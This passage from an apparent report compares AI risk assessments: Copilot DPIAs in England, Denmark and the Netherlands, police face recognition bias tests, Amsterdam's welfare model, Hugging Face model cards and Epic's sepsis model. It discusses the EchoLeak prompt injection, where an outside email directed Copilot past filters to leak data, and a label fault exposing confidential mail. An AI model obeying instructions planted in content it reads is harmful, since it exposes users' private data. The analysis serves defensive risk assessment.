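Microsoft tells customers that the form is a general guide, that they must add their own risks, and that they should review the DPIA when new features arrive. Its detailed account of what Copilot reads is probably better than most customers could write themselves. But a customer who relied on the suggested risks would not be reminded to consider prompt injection. This is the clearest case here of a risk missing from the form. Microsoft knew about the danger, since it published its own guide to defending against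 it a month later.

### Denmark's 245 pages

The Danish DPIA of February 2026 is far longer than NHS England's and addresses AI more closely. It covers three uses: internal casework, an internal support chat, and help with cases concerning citizens. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, the state's IT provider, name eleven risks, including false answers that lead to wrong decisions, biased results, staff who approve Copilot's drafts without real scrutiny, and harmful changes to Microsoft's terms or to how Copilot works. They conclude that the remaining risk is low to medium and that authorities do not need to consult the regulator.

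Prompt injection isn't one of the eleven, but it appears in the security chapter, which reproduces Microsoft's description from October 2024. That description lists filters, human approval for actions such as sending an email, and the removal of unnecessary routes for data to leave. EchoLeak got past the filter and used a route that was still open. The Danish agencies were using Microsoft's description 16 months after it was written and eight months after the EchoLeak disclosure.

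Microsoft also states in its description that an attacker can reach only what the user can reach. This is true, but it offers little reassurance if Copilot is a "clone" of the user, because an attacker who controls it could quickly search every badly filed document the user has permission to open.

How the agencies chose risks may explain the omission. They based the assessment on the specific circumstances of the planned uses and left out purely hypothetical scenarios. This keeps unlikely scenarios out of a DPIA, but much of threat modeling consists of working out attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Prompt injection against Copilot was also no longer hypothetical by February 2026, as researchers had demonstrated it at least twice.

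The likelihood scale would have been a problem even if the list had included prompt injection. The scale comes from the Danish regulator's template and gives the lowest score to events that the organisation has never experienced, or that are known from only a few separate incidents elsewhere. EchoLeak had no known victims, so it would probably have scored near the bottom.

The agencies also told each authority to write its own security risk assessment for Copilot. The authorities that use Statens It have about 42,000 users between them. Local assessments make sense for permissions and sensitive files, which differ between authorities, but less sense for Microsoft's filters, which are the same for everyone. Small authorities have less expertise and bargaining power than the central agencies, and may each copy the same paragraph from Microsoft.

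Under an EDPB opinion cited in the Danish DPIA, organisations may rely on a supplier's information if it seems complete and accurate, but should check it more closely when the processing is high-risk. This can lead to circular reasoning, because an organisation that accepts the vendor's assurances when it rates the risk may decide that the risk is low, and then that the assurances need little checking.

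### What the Dutch testers found

In 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, worked with the consultancy Privacy Company on a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The DPIA is 213 pages long, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the team that manages the Dutch government's dealings with Microsoft, attributes the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about the personal data it processed. People couldn't fully exercise their right to see their data, and organisations couldn't ensure that the data was accurate or control what Microsoft collected.

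PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reports that SURF advised school boards not to use Copilot for the time being. SLM Rijk likewise concluded that government bodies could not yet use it lawfully, although small, well-supervised pilots could continue.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Privacy Company intercepted network traffic while using Copilot and found 208 types of telemetry event, which are records that software sends its maker about how people use it. In another test, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same source for all of them, one of the ten articles available in SharePoint.

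By September 2025, two of the four high risks had fallen to medium and the other two to low, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The updated DPIA listed two medium and nine low risks in all. One medium risk was that Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data. The other was that Microsoft kept data about people's use of Copilot for 18 months, pseudonymised by replacing direct identifiers with codes.

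A security threat model would probably have missed both the inaccurate output and the 18-month retention period, because neither requires an attacker. If a manager asks Copilot to summarise an employee's work and the summary wrongly includes a missed deadline, the employee could suffer even though every security control worked. The retention period is Microsoft's deliberate policy. A security team might want to shorten it so that a thief would find less, but it would not normally ask, as privacy law requires, whether Microsoft needs the data at all.

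DPIAs can also show that organisations set up the same product differently. The ICO planned to delete users' prompts after 7 days, while NHS England keeps prompts and answers for 180 days. Either period could be acceptable, but an assessor has to know the local setting to judge it.

In response to the Dutch findings, Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, promised to give the Dutch government more information by 4 April 2025 about how the company handles accuracy, and proposed regular meetings until then. SURF later dropped its blanket advice against Copilot and recommended cautious use. A single school could hardly have obtained this response from Microsoft, but SURF and SLM Rijk negotiated for a large part of the public sector.

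Privacy Company warns that the low risks are only low if organisations take the recommended measures, which include blocking Copilot's access to Bing. Kimmijser (2026), who works for Microsoft, reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the May 2026 reassessment left the two medium risks and the advice unchanged. Kimmijser replies that users should check Copilot's output because it supports them rather than deciding for them, and that 18 months is a maximum and doesn't apply to customers' own content. Kuipers (2026) reports in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that in September 2026 the University of Twente was preparing a pilot for 250 employees.

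Prompt injection is not one of the two medium risks in the Dutch DPIA, but it could be among the nine low risks, which Privacy Company's summary doesn't name. There is therefore no basis for saying that the DPIA missed it. Network tests of what Copilot sends to Microsoft would not by themselves show whether an outsider's email could control Copilot.

SLM Rijk also voluntarily began a fundamental rights assessment of Copilot, but suspended it because the method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI. The students in Johnson and Heidari's study had similar trouble when they applied Canada's form to a general-purpose chatbot. Questions about the effects of a decision are hard to answer for a tool that can summarise both a lunch menu and a disciplinary file.

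### Emails labelled confidential

The second failure involved sensitivity labels, which organisations attach to emails and files to restrict their use. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a web guide to writing these assessments, reports that in January 2026 a fault caused Copilot to summarise emails labelled confidential. The details are less certain than those of EchoLeak because they come from this guide rather than from Microsoft.

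If the report is right, the fault undermined a safeguard that several of these documents depend on. NHS England planned to configure its "Official Sensitive" labels so that Copilot could not read files carrying them. Davenport cites such technical controls as a reason for reducing the risk of unauthorised access from medium to low. The Danish DPIA also relies on Copilot to respect labels.

The failure was most likely introduced after the assessment. Labels may have worked in July 2025 and stopped working because of a later change to Microsoft's software. If the weakness was there all along, NHS England accepted the safeguard without checking it. An administrator could detect either problem by labelling a dummy email confidential, asking Copilot to summarise it, and repeating the test every month. The test requires no knowledge of Microsoft's code, and a DPIA could include it as easily as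 a threat model could.

A threat model limited to attackers might also have missed this fault, because no outsider was involved. One that covered how each safeguard could fail would have been more likely to reveal it.

### Whether a DPIA should catch an attack

Privacy officers could reply that a DPIA is meant to examine whether an organisation may process personal data and how that would affect people, not to test security. The GDPR covers security in a separate article. A 30-page privacy document can't reproduce the work of a company like Aim Security. By this standard, the Danish agencies did nothing wrong when they left the security assessment to each authority.

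The reply is right about the testing, but it doesn't justify leaving out the risk. A stranger who reads an employee's medical correspondence harms that employee, whatever the technique. NHS England's DPIA includes data breaches, and Microsoft's form includes phishing and stolen passwords. If a document covers outsiders who steal passwords, limited scope is not a reason to omit outsiders who send instructions to the AI.

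A threat model would not necessarily have prevented EchoLeak either. It would have led a customer to ask what stops Copilot from following instructions in an outside email, and Microsoft would probably have pointed to the filters that failed. But a team that doubted the filters could still have tightened file permissions first, or kept Copilot away from the most sensitive mailboxes, which would have limited what any successful attack could steal.

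The two kinds of work can also be split between documents, as long as someone checks that both get done. The ICO's form has a direct question about this, and the reviewers demanded a security assessment because the answer was "no." NHS England's form instead has a question about which security controls are in place, and a writer can answer it by listing Microsoft's features.

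## Checks for bias in Welsh police face recognition and Amsterdam welfare screening

An assessment form can include a question about whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, but answering it requires testing the system. South Wales Police assessed its face recognition on paper but still had not had it tested for bias when a court ruled against the force in 2020. Amsterdam worked much harder on fairness when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias and revised it, but the model was still biased when tried on real applications.

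### What South Wales Police put on paper

South Wales Police used a face recognition system called AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Cameras on police vehicles or poles filmed passers-by, and software from the Japanese company NEC compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. The software gave each comparison a similarity score and raised an alert if the score passed a threshold, which the police could change. An officer then looked at both pictures. If the officer agreed that they matched, colleagues nearby might stop the person.

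Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force in court. He lost in 2019 but won on appeal on three of his five grounds in August 2020.

The force had written a fairly serious data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It covered how AFR Locate worked and how long the force kept each kind of data, from immediate deletion of faces that matched nobody to 31 days for camera footage. The force acknowledged that people might find the technology intrusive, and stated that it wanted to process as many faces as possible. It also discussed the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and concluded that the planned use would respect that right.

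The court disagreed with that conclusion. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, since one category was "persons where intelligence is required". The use of AFR Locate therefore breached Article 8. Because the DPIA assumed there was no breach, the court held that it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures to address them. The form included the relevant question, but the force answered it incorrectly. A threat modeler might have found the same gap by asking how an officer could misuse the watchlist.

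A lawyer for the Information Commissioner also criticised the DPIA for ignoring racial and gender bias. The court didn't rule on this criticism because it fell outside the ground of appeal, so the judgment doesn't establish that a DPIA has to cover bias. Bridges won his argument about bias under equality law instead.

### Why the force didn't know whether its software was biased

British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that this includes taking reasonable steps to find out what they don't yet know. In April 2017 the force completed an equality impact assessment, headed "Initial Assessment", which raised no concerns that the force thought worth investigating. It had not done another by the time of the appeal.

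The force relied partly on figures from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found 82 correct and 208 false. White northern Europeans accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and Edgell reported that he had seen no bias.

The court objected that Edgell didn't know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. By his percentages, about 205 of the false alerts concerned white people and 3 concerned anyone else. Those counts could mean a higher error rate for either group, depending on how many people from each were scanned. In a hypothetical scan of 100,000 people, if only 500 were not white, the software wrongly flagged 0.6% of them and 0.2% of white people, so it was three times as likely to make a mistake with someone who wasn't white. If 10,000 were not white, it wrongly flagged only 0.03% of them and still about 0.2%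 of white people.

The force immediately deleted faces that produced no match, so nobody could count them later. This was one of the better privacy safeguards in the DPIA, but it also destroyed the data that a bias check would have used.

In Edgell's figures, 82% of alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. A number of the false alerts for women matched them mainly to the same two people. NEC calls such a person a "lamb", meaning that their features are generic enough to resemble many other people's. An operator of this system who knew this could have treated alerts for those two with more suspicion.

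The force also pointed to a statement from NEC that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC treated the details as commercially sensitive. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that a public body can't discharge its own duty by relying on such a statement. The ICO team that relied on Microsoft's description of Copilot's defences was in a similar position.

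The remaining defence was that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it. The court answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers.

The court had no evidence that the software was biased. The force breached its duty by failing to find out whether it was. Of the five kinds of miss, this was an answer given on trust.

A better template could have prevented this failure. If the equality form had included a compulsory question such as "What is the false alert rate for each ethnic group, and who measured it?", the force would have had to commission a test or leave a visible blank. Someone could think of that question without studying the design of AFR Locate, so threat modeling has no obvious advantage here.

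### What later tests measured

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, later ran a test for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, avoided the problem of the deleted faces by using volunteers. About 400 actors and police cadets, whose ethnicity, sex and age were on record, walked past the cameras around ten times each at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Mansfield then replayed the footage against 178,000 police photographs of other people, so any match with a volunteer was an error.

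The National Physical Laboratory has since reused these faces to test other products. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's software, which British police use to search the Police National Database for an unknown suspect's face. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the live system that Essex Police uses.

| Software | Threshold | Correct identifications | False matches, Black | False matches, Asian | False matches, White |
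|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, live cameras | 0.60 | 85% | 4 people | 2 people | 0 people |
| NEC, live cameras | 0.56 | 94% | 22 people | 8 people | 3 people |
| Cognitec, database search | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cognitec, database search | 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Corsight, live cameras | 55 | 89.3% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Corsight, live cameras | 50 | 91.7% | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

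For NEC, the table gives the number of volunteers whom the software falsely matched at least once. For the other two, it gives the percentage of searches or walks that led to a false match. Each company has its own scoring scale, so thresholds can't be compared between products. The lists of photographs were also about ten or more times as long as most live watchlists, which makes the false match rates for live cameras much higher than they would be on the street.

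At a lower threshold, all three products find more of the people the police are looking for but also produce more false matches. The extra false matches mostly affect Black people and, in the database search, Asian people too. The difference between groups was statistically significant at the lower threshold for each product.

Averages by ethnicity can also hide large differences between women and men. In the database search at 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.70, it was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for white men. The 0.04% for white people probably represents a single false match, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio between groups, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

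Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches, but the inequality shifted to correct identifications. The software then correctly identified 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

The results at the higher live thresholds rest on too few errors to rule out bias. Mansfield rated the NEC software "equitable" at 0.60 because the imbalance between groups was not statistically significant. But only six people had false matches at that setting, all of them Black or Asian, and a test with so few errors can detect only a very large difference. Corsight's figures at 55 come from seven false alerts involving three people. The better argument for these settings is that false alerts are rare for everybody. Mansfield estimates one for every 6,000 people who pass the NEC cameras at 0.60 with a watchlist of 10,000.

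The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. With Corsight's threshold at 50, the laboratory estimates a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women when the watchlist has 18,000 photographs, and about 1 in 3,700 when it has 1,800. Police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. The laboratory therefore judged the same software, at the same threshold, inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. A generic template can include a question about bias, but the answer depends on how a particular force sets up its system, which a tick beside "tested for bias" would not record.

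These tests can't establish whether the software that scanned Bridges was biased, because Mansfield tested a newer version that was considerably more accurate than its predecessors.

### Two tests in Essex and one ignored result

Essex Police began regular use of live face recognition in August 2024. Its equality impact assessment, Essex Police (2026), lists American test results that the supplier provided during procurement. The force later commissioned two independent studies, from the University of Cambridge and the NPL.

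Two tests of the facial recognition system used by Essex police seemed to disagree. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras. The system identified about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. The force paused its deployments and waited for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which found that the system identified 89% of people and that the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

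Both studies used a threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* and the NPL's own figures. The difference in accuracy is probably due more to the test conditions, since the NPL replayed its 2022 footage from London and Cardiff. The NPL's identification rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, a difference in the same direction as the Cambridge result.

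If white suspects are more likely to walk past unnoticed, the police are enforcing the law unevenly, even with no false alerts. This is true even if, as the police could argue, a correct match does no injustice to a wanted person.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force later chose its settings. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser advised against a threshold below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. Lowering it from 55 to 51 would have found 1.7% more people, which he thought was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. The force chose 55 and resumed using the system in April 2026. Biometric Update reports a company announcement that the system has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That is encouraging about false alerts, but it doesn't address the Cambridge finding about who gets correctly identified.

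Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known for more than a year about bias in the facial recognition used with the Police National Database. Forces complained that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias. More testing would not have helped in this case, because the police already knew about the problem. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

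The check by a human officer has also proved weak in places. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* story, describes an inspection of database searches. Inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. This supports the Court of Appeal's doubts about treating the officer as a failsafe. In November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

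### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam investigates welfare applications that it suspects may not be lawful. Smart Check was a model to help staff decide which ones to look into. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, it lists three assessments:

- a DPIA
- an IAMA, which is a Dutch assessment of how an algorithm affects human rights
- an assessment under the "Ethical Guide".

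Amsterdam also tested its model for bias, which South Wales Police had not done before the judgment. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project, and the Pulitzer Center republished it. The city had given the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants. They wrote that the city followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money on the project.

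Early tests showed bias, and the city revised the model before using it on any live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women. The reporters write that the city found the system was still not "fair and effective" and abandoned it. The register lists September 2023 as the end date.

The decision was probably easier because Smart Check was not much better than staff at finding incorrect applications. If it had been, the city would have had a reason to try another correction. Without that benefit, it was hard to justify putting more applicants through the experiment.

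### How a model can pass on old files and fail on new applicants

For example, a hypothetical model might flag every applicant whose bank statements show irregular deposits. The fairness test would compare how often the model flags honest women and honest men.

| | Honest applicants | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past files, women | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Past files, men | 300 | 60 | 20% |
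| Live trial, women | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Live trial, men | 400 | 80 | 20% |

The model passes the check on the past files because the rates are equal. In the live trial, the same model wrongly flags honest women one and a half times as often as honest men, because the people are different.

The past files might contain only cases that staff chose to investigate. If staff rarely investigated single mothers who get small sums from relatives, the files would include few of them. But these women often apply for welfare, and their deposits are irregular. The model would then flag them all as suspicious, and nobody could have predicted this from the old files.

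Correcting the model before the trial doesn't necessarily help. A team can retrain it to equalize the rates for the people in the old files, but the gap can reappear with new applicants, or a different group can end up worse off.

A gap can also go unnoticed in a small sample. If the past files had included only 20 honest women, a true rate of 30% would mean six wrongful flags on average. But there could easily be only four by chance, which would look like a rate of 20%.

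Testing a model on the people it will be used on avoids the problem with old files, and a hospital can do the same by testing a bought-in model on its own patients. But a live trial is harder to measure than it appears from the table, because the city only learns whether an applicant was honest if someone investigates. If staff investigate only the flagged applications, they don't know how many honest women the model left alone and can't calculate the 30%. The deleted faces in South Wales create the same difficulty. One solution is to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications too, although that means bothering people whom nobody suspects.

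Smart Check doesn't fit neatly into the five kinds of miss, because the city asked the right question and backed its answer with tests. The closest is "answered on trust", since a test on past data relies on new applicants being similar to past ones, but that seems harsh when the city then checked whether they were. A threat modeler who asked how each past case got into the files might have predicted that new applicants would differ. I doubt anyone could have worked out from a diagram which group would lose out, or by how much.

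### Whether to build it at all

Representatives of welfare recipients objected to the project, arguing that the city should have been asking whether to build the system, not only how to make it fair. City officials believed they could build technology that would prevent fraud and still protect citizens' rights, and they went ahead with the trial.

The representatives had a strong point. Equal error rates only mean that a model burdens different groups equally, so closing the gap between groups does not address how heavy that burden is. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 20% of honest women and 20% of honest men, it would have passed the test in the table, but one in five honest applicants would still have faced an investigation when they needed money.

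The city's argument is that rejecting the model would not have ended the investigations, because staff would still have chosen which applications to investigate, and they may be biased too. A model at least applies the same rule to everyone, and outsiders can test it, as the reporters did.

A DPIA is supposed to address this disagreement, since the law requires an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. But a team that has already decided to build a system is badly placed to make that assessment. Before the trial began, the city would have done better to set how much Smart Check had to outperform its own staff and how many wrongful investigations it would accept, and to let the recipients' representatives argue over those numbers.

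## Model cards on Hugging Face and the Epic sepsis model

Amsterdam could test Smart Check thoroughly because the city was building the model itself. Most organisations download or buy a model that someone else trained, and much of what they know about its weaknesses comes from the developer's documentation. The standard form for this documentation is the model card, but most developers on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, write nothing about risk in theirs. Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, published accuracy figures for its sepsis warning model, but the model performed much worse when researchers tested it at other hospitals.

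### What a model card is for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages of standard information with every model they release. Mitchell and colleagues had noticed that systematic errors in commercial AI were discovered only after it was in use and the people it failed had complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition could not detect her face, and later helped to show that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. A developer who has to publish results for each group must first measure them. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted buyers to see which uses a model was unsuited to.

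The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version it is |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect the results |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and any score at which the model acts |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing it |
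| Training data | The same for the training data, if the developer can share it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns |

Results for combinations of groups would reveal a problem like the police database software's many false matches for Black women. The section on intended use works like a warning label on a toy. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples is a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is precise enough for a buyer to act on.

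None of the nine headings is about people who would misuse the model on purpose, although a developer could cover them under ethical considerations.

### Half a million cards

Hugging Face puts the label "Model Card" on whatever description a developer uploads. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) notes that the site doesn't check the content. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 32,111 cards from 2022 and found that developers had filled in the training section in 74% of them but the limitations section in only 17%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a completed limitations section.

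The largest study of these cards is by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected every card on the site in July 2024 and searched for sections on risk:

| Hugging Face in July 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 |
| Cards with substantive information about risk | 9,668 |
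| Cards with a risk section that isn't a copy of another card's | 2,672 |

About 85% of the risk-related sections had no substantive content. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's default prompt for details of the risks, and most of the others referred readers to a different card. Only about 2% of all the cards therefore contained any information about risk.

The default text shows that a template can include the right question and still get no answer. Risk documentation may also be getting worse. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk-related section fell from 17% to 14%, and the average length of the original risk sections fell from 883 characters to 760.

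Developers copied 96% of the risk-related sections word for word, including those with the default text. Rao and colleagues suspect that copying has increased because many new models are adapted versions of older ones. Copying makes some sense, since an adapted model often inherits the original's biases, but a copied section can't cover what the adaptation changed. If someone retrains a general chatbot on medical questions, the old warning about stereotypes may still apply, but there will be no warning about the new danger of wrong doses.

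Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. The employee hadn't built the models, so 40 minutes probably covers what an informed outsider can find out, without any new testing. That is still little work for a model with thousands of users. An empty risk section does little harm for a hobbyist's experiment that nobody downloads, but the totals above count both kinds of model equally.

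*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 newer Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned uses to avoid, though often superficially. These shares are much higher than Rao and colleagues', but a sample of 100 varied models is hard to compare with the whole site.

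The 100 cards contained 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Rao and colleagues probably missed some risk sections because of this variation, since they found them by searching for words such as "limitations", "bias" and "misuse". The variation also defeats much of the purpose of a template, because a buyer comparing two models must first find where each developer put the relevant facts.

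Mamirov and colleagues also scored the public documentation of 50 models, including those from leading developers, which now publish longer "system cards". xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The biggest gaps were in deceptive behaviour (148 of 200 possible points lost), hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact (124 lost), and child safety (116 lost). Each topic was worth up to 4 points per model.

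Three language models scored the cards by majority vote, and the whole exercise cost less than $3. At that price, a regulator or a large buyer could check every card for gaps. But the scoring only measured whether developers had published detailed information, so a detailed but wrong answer could earn full marks.

### Developers' worries and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers named with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI:

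| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system itself | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

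Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which together account for about half of the incidents. The largest difference between the risks they described and the incidents is in malicious use. Most of the malicious use incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

This pattern makes sense. When developers test their models, they notice that a speech model struggles with certain dialects or that an image model is biased "toward anime female characters", but they don't see what a scammer does with the model six months later. One developer of a text-to-video model did warn that it "outputs realistic faces", which is the first step of a threat model, but didn't describe who might use the faces, against whom, or what could stop them.

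Academic researchers covered malicious use somewhat better. It made up 17% of the risks in the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from published frameworks. A list of risks from outside the development team might therefore fill some of the gap in developers' coverage.

However, the table can't show that any particular card missed a failure. Most of the incidents have no known link to the models on Hugging Face, and many of those models may be useless to a scammer. For example, a developer probably makes no mistake by leaving fraud out of the card for a program that sorts product reviews.

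The percentages also need careful interpretation because they must add up to 100%. If a developer who has listed one risk of bias and one of fraud adds three more risks of bias, fraud falls from 50% of the list to 20%, even though the card's coverage of fraud hasn't changed.

Copied cards distort the developers' side further. Rao and colleagues based the percentages on all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, so a warning in one popular card counted again every time someone copied it. They argue that the same harm can also appear in several news reports, but the database groups reports about one event into a single incident, so the two sides are counted differently. The percentages show what a reader browsing the site would come across better than they show how many developers thought about each risk for themselves.

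GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extracted the risks from the cards and sorted them into categories. It sorted each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. Its choices matched human judgment for 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and for 83% of the risks in the MIT collection. Many of the mismatches with the MIT labels were risks it had placed under malicious use or misinformation, where categories often overlap. The researchers later reviewed the whole catalogue by hand and found less than 1% in the wrong category. They don't report a similar review of the incidents, but sorting errors would have to be very large to explain a difference between 4% and 22%.

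News coverage probably distorts the data more. A deepfake of a politician makes a good story, while a hiring model that ranks some applicants too low may never be noticed. Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems account for only 1% of the incidents, so an organisation that set its priorities from this database would put little effort into stopping attacks like EchoLeak. An organisation can use incident records to find harms that developers forget, but not to estimate how likely each one is.

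### Suggestions from similar models

If developers struggle to think of risks, software could suggest some. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the 2,672 original risk sections for the models most similar to a new one, and also searches 649 real incidents. GPT-4o then rewrites the relevant risks for the new model, matches them to four likely uses and suggests ways to reduce them. The tool ranks risks higher if they apply to more of the uses or have already caused harm.

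The researchers first tested the tool on popular models whose developers had written good risk sections. When it drew on the ten most similar cards, it found about 75% of the risks the developers had named. Only about 20% of its suggestions matched anything in the developers' cards, but many of the others were reasonable. For example, the tool added hallucination and malicious use to the developer's list for a Google text model. But this test measures agreement with developers, so it can't show whether the tool finds the risks that developers usually miss.

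Next, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a chatbot for screening job applicants, one using an ordinary model card's risk section and the other using a RiskRAG report. On a five-point scale, they rated the reports 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the cards, and 74% preferred the reports. Their ratings of how relevant the two documents were to the hiring task did not differ significantly. This is disappointing for a tool meant to make risk sections more specific, although the ordinary cards also scored above 4 for relevance.

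In the last study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models for a media company and explained their choice, and three of the researchers graded the explanations. With RiskRAG, developers named significantly more risks and remedies, and designers named significantly more risks. Media professionals improved too, but the difference could have been due to chance. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading about risks, which may be a good thing. Their confidence did not fall significantly more with RiskRAG than with an ordinary card, so any reasonable description of the risks might have had this effect.

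These studies are good evidence that people write better risk explanations when they are given suggestions. They don't show that the suggestions prevent failures, because nobody deployed the models or tracked what went wrong. Some suggestions can also be wrong. One was that a model might create misleading images, although that model could only take images as input and produce text. A developer would catch this error immediately, but a buyer in a hurry might not.

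RiskRAG is more specific than a generic form but less specific than a threat model. Its questions depend on the model, but its answers come from other people's models and past incidents. Its output could include a warning to a hospital that medical models often do worse with new patients, but it would have no information about how this hospital's patients differ.

### Epic's sepsis warning

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic released a model that calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

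Epic's information sheet for the model served much the same purpose as a model card. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, based on tests at three sites. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would get 1, and a coin flip would get 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63.

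Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays (6,971). Only 843 of the stays with alerts, or 12%, involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. Staff would therefore have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case. Doctors had already spotted many of the patients that the model caught. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert is most valuable.

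### Why the figures differed

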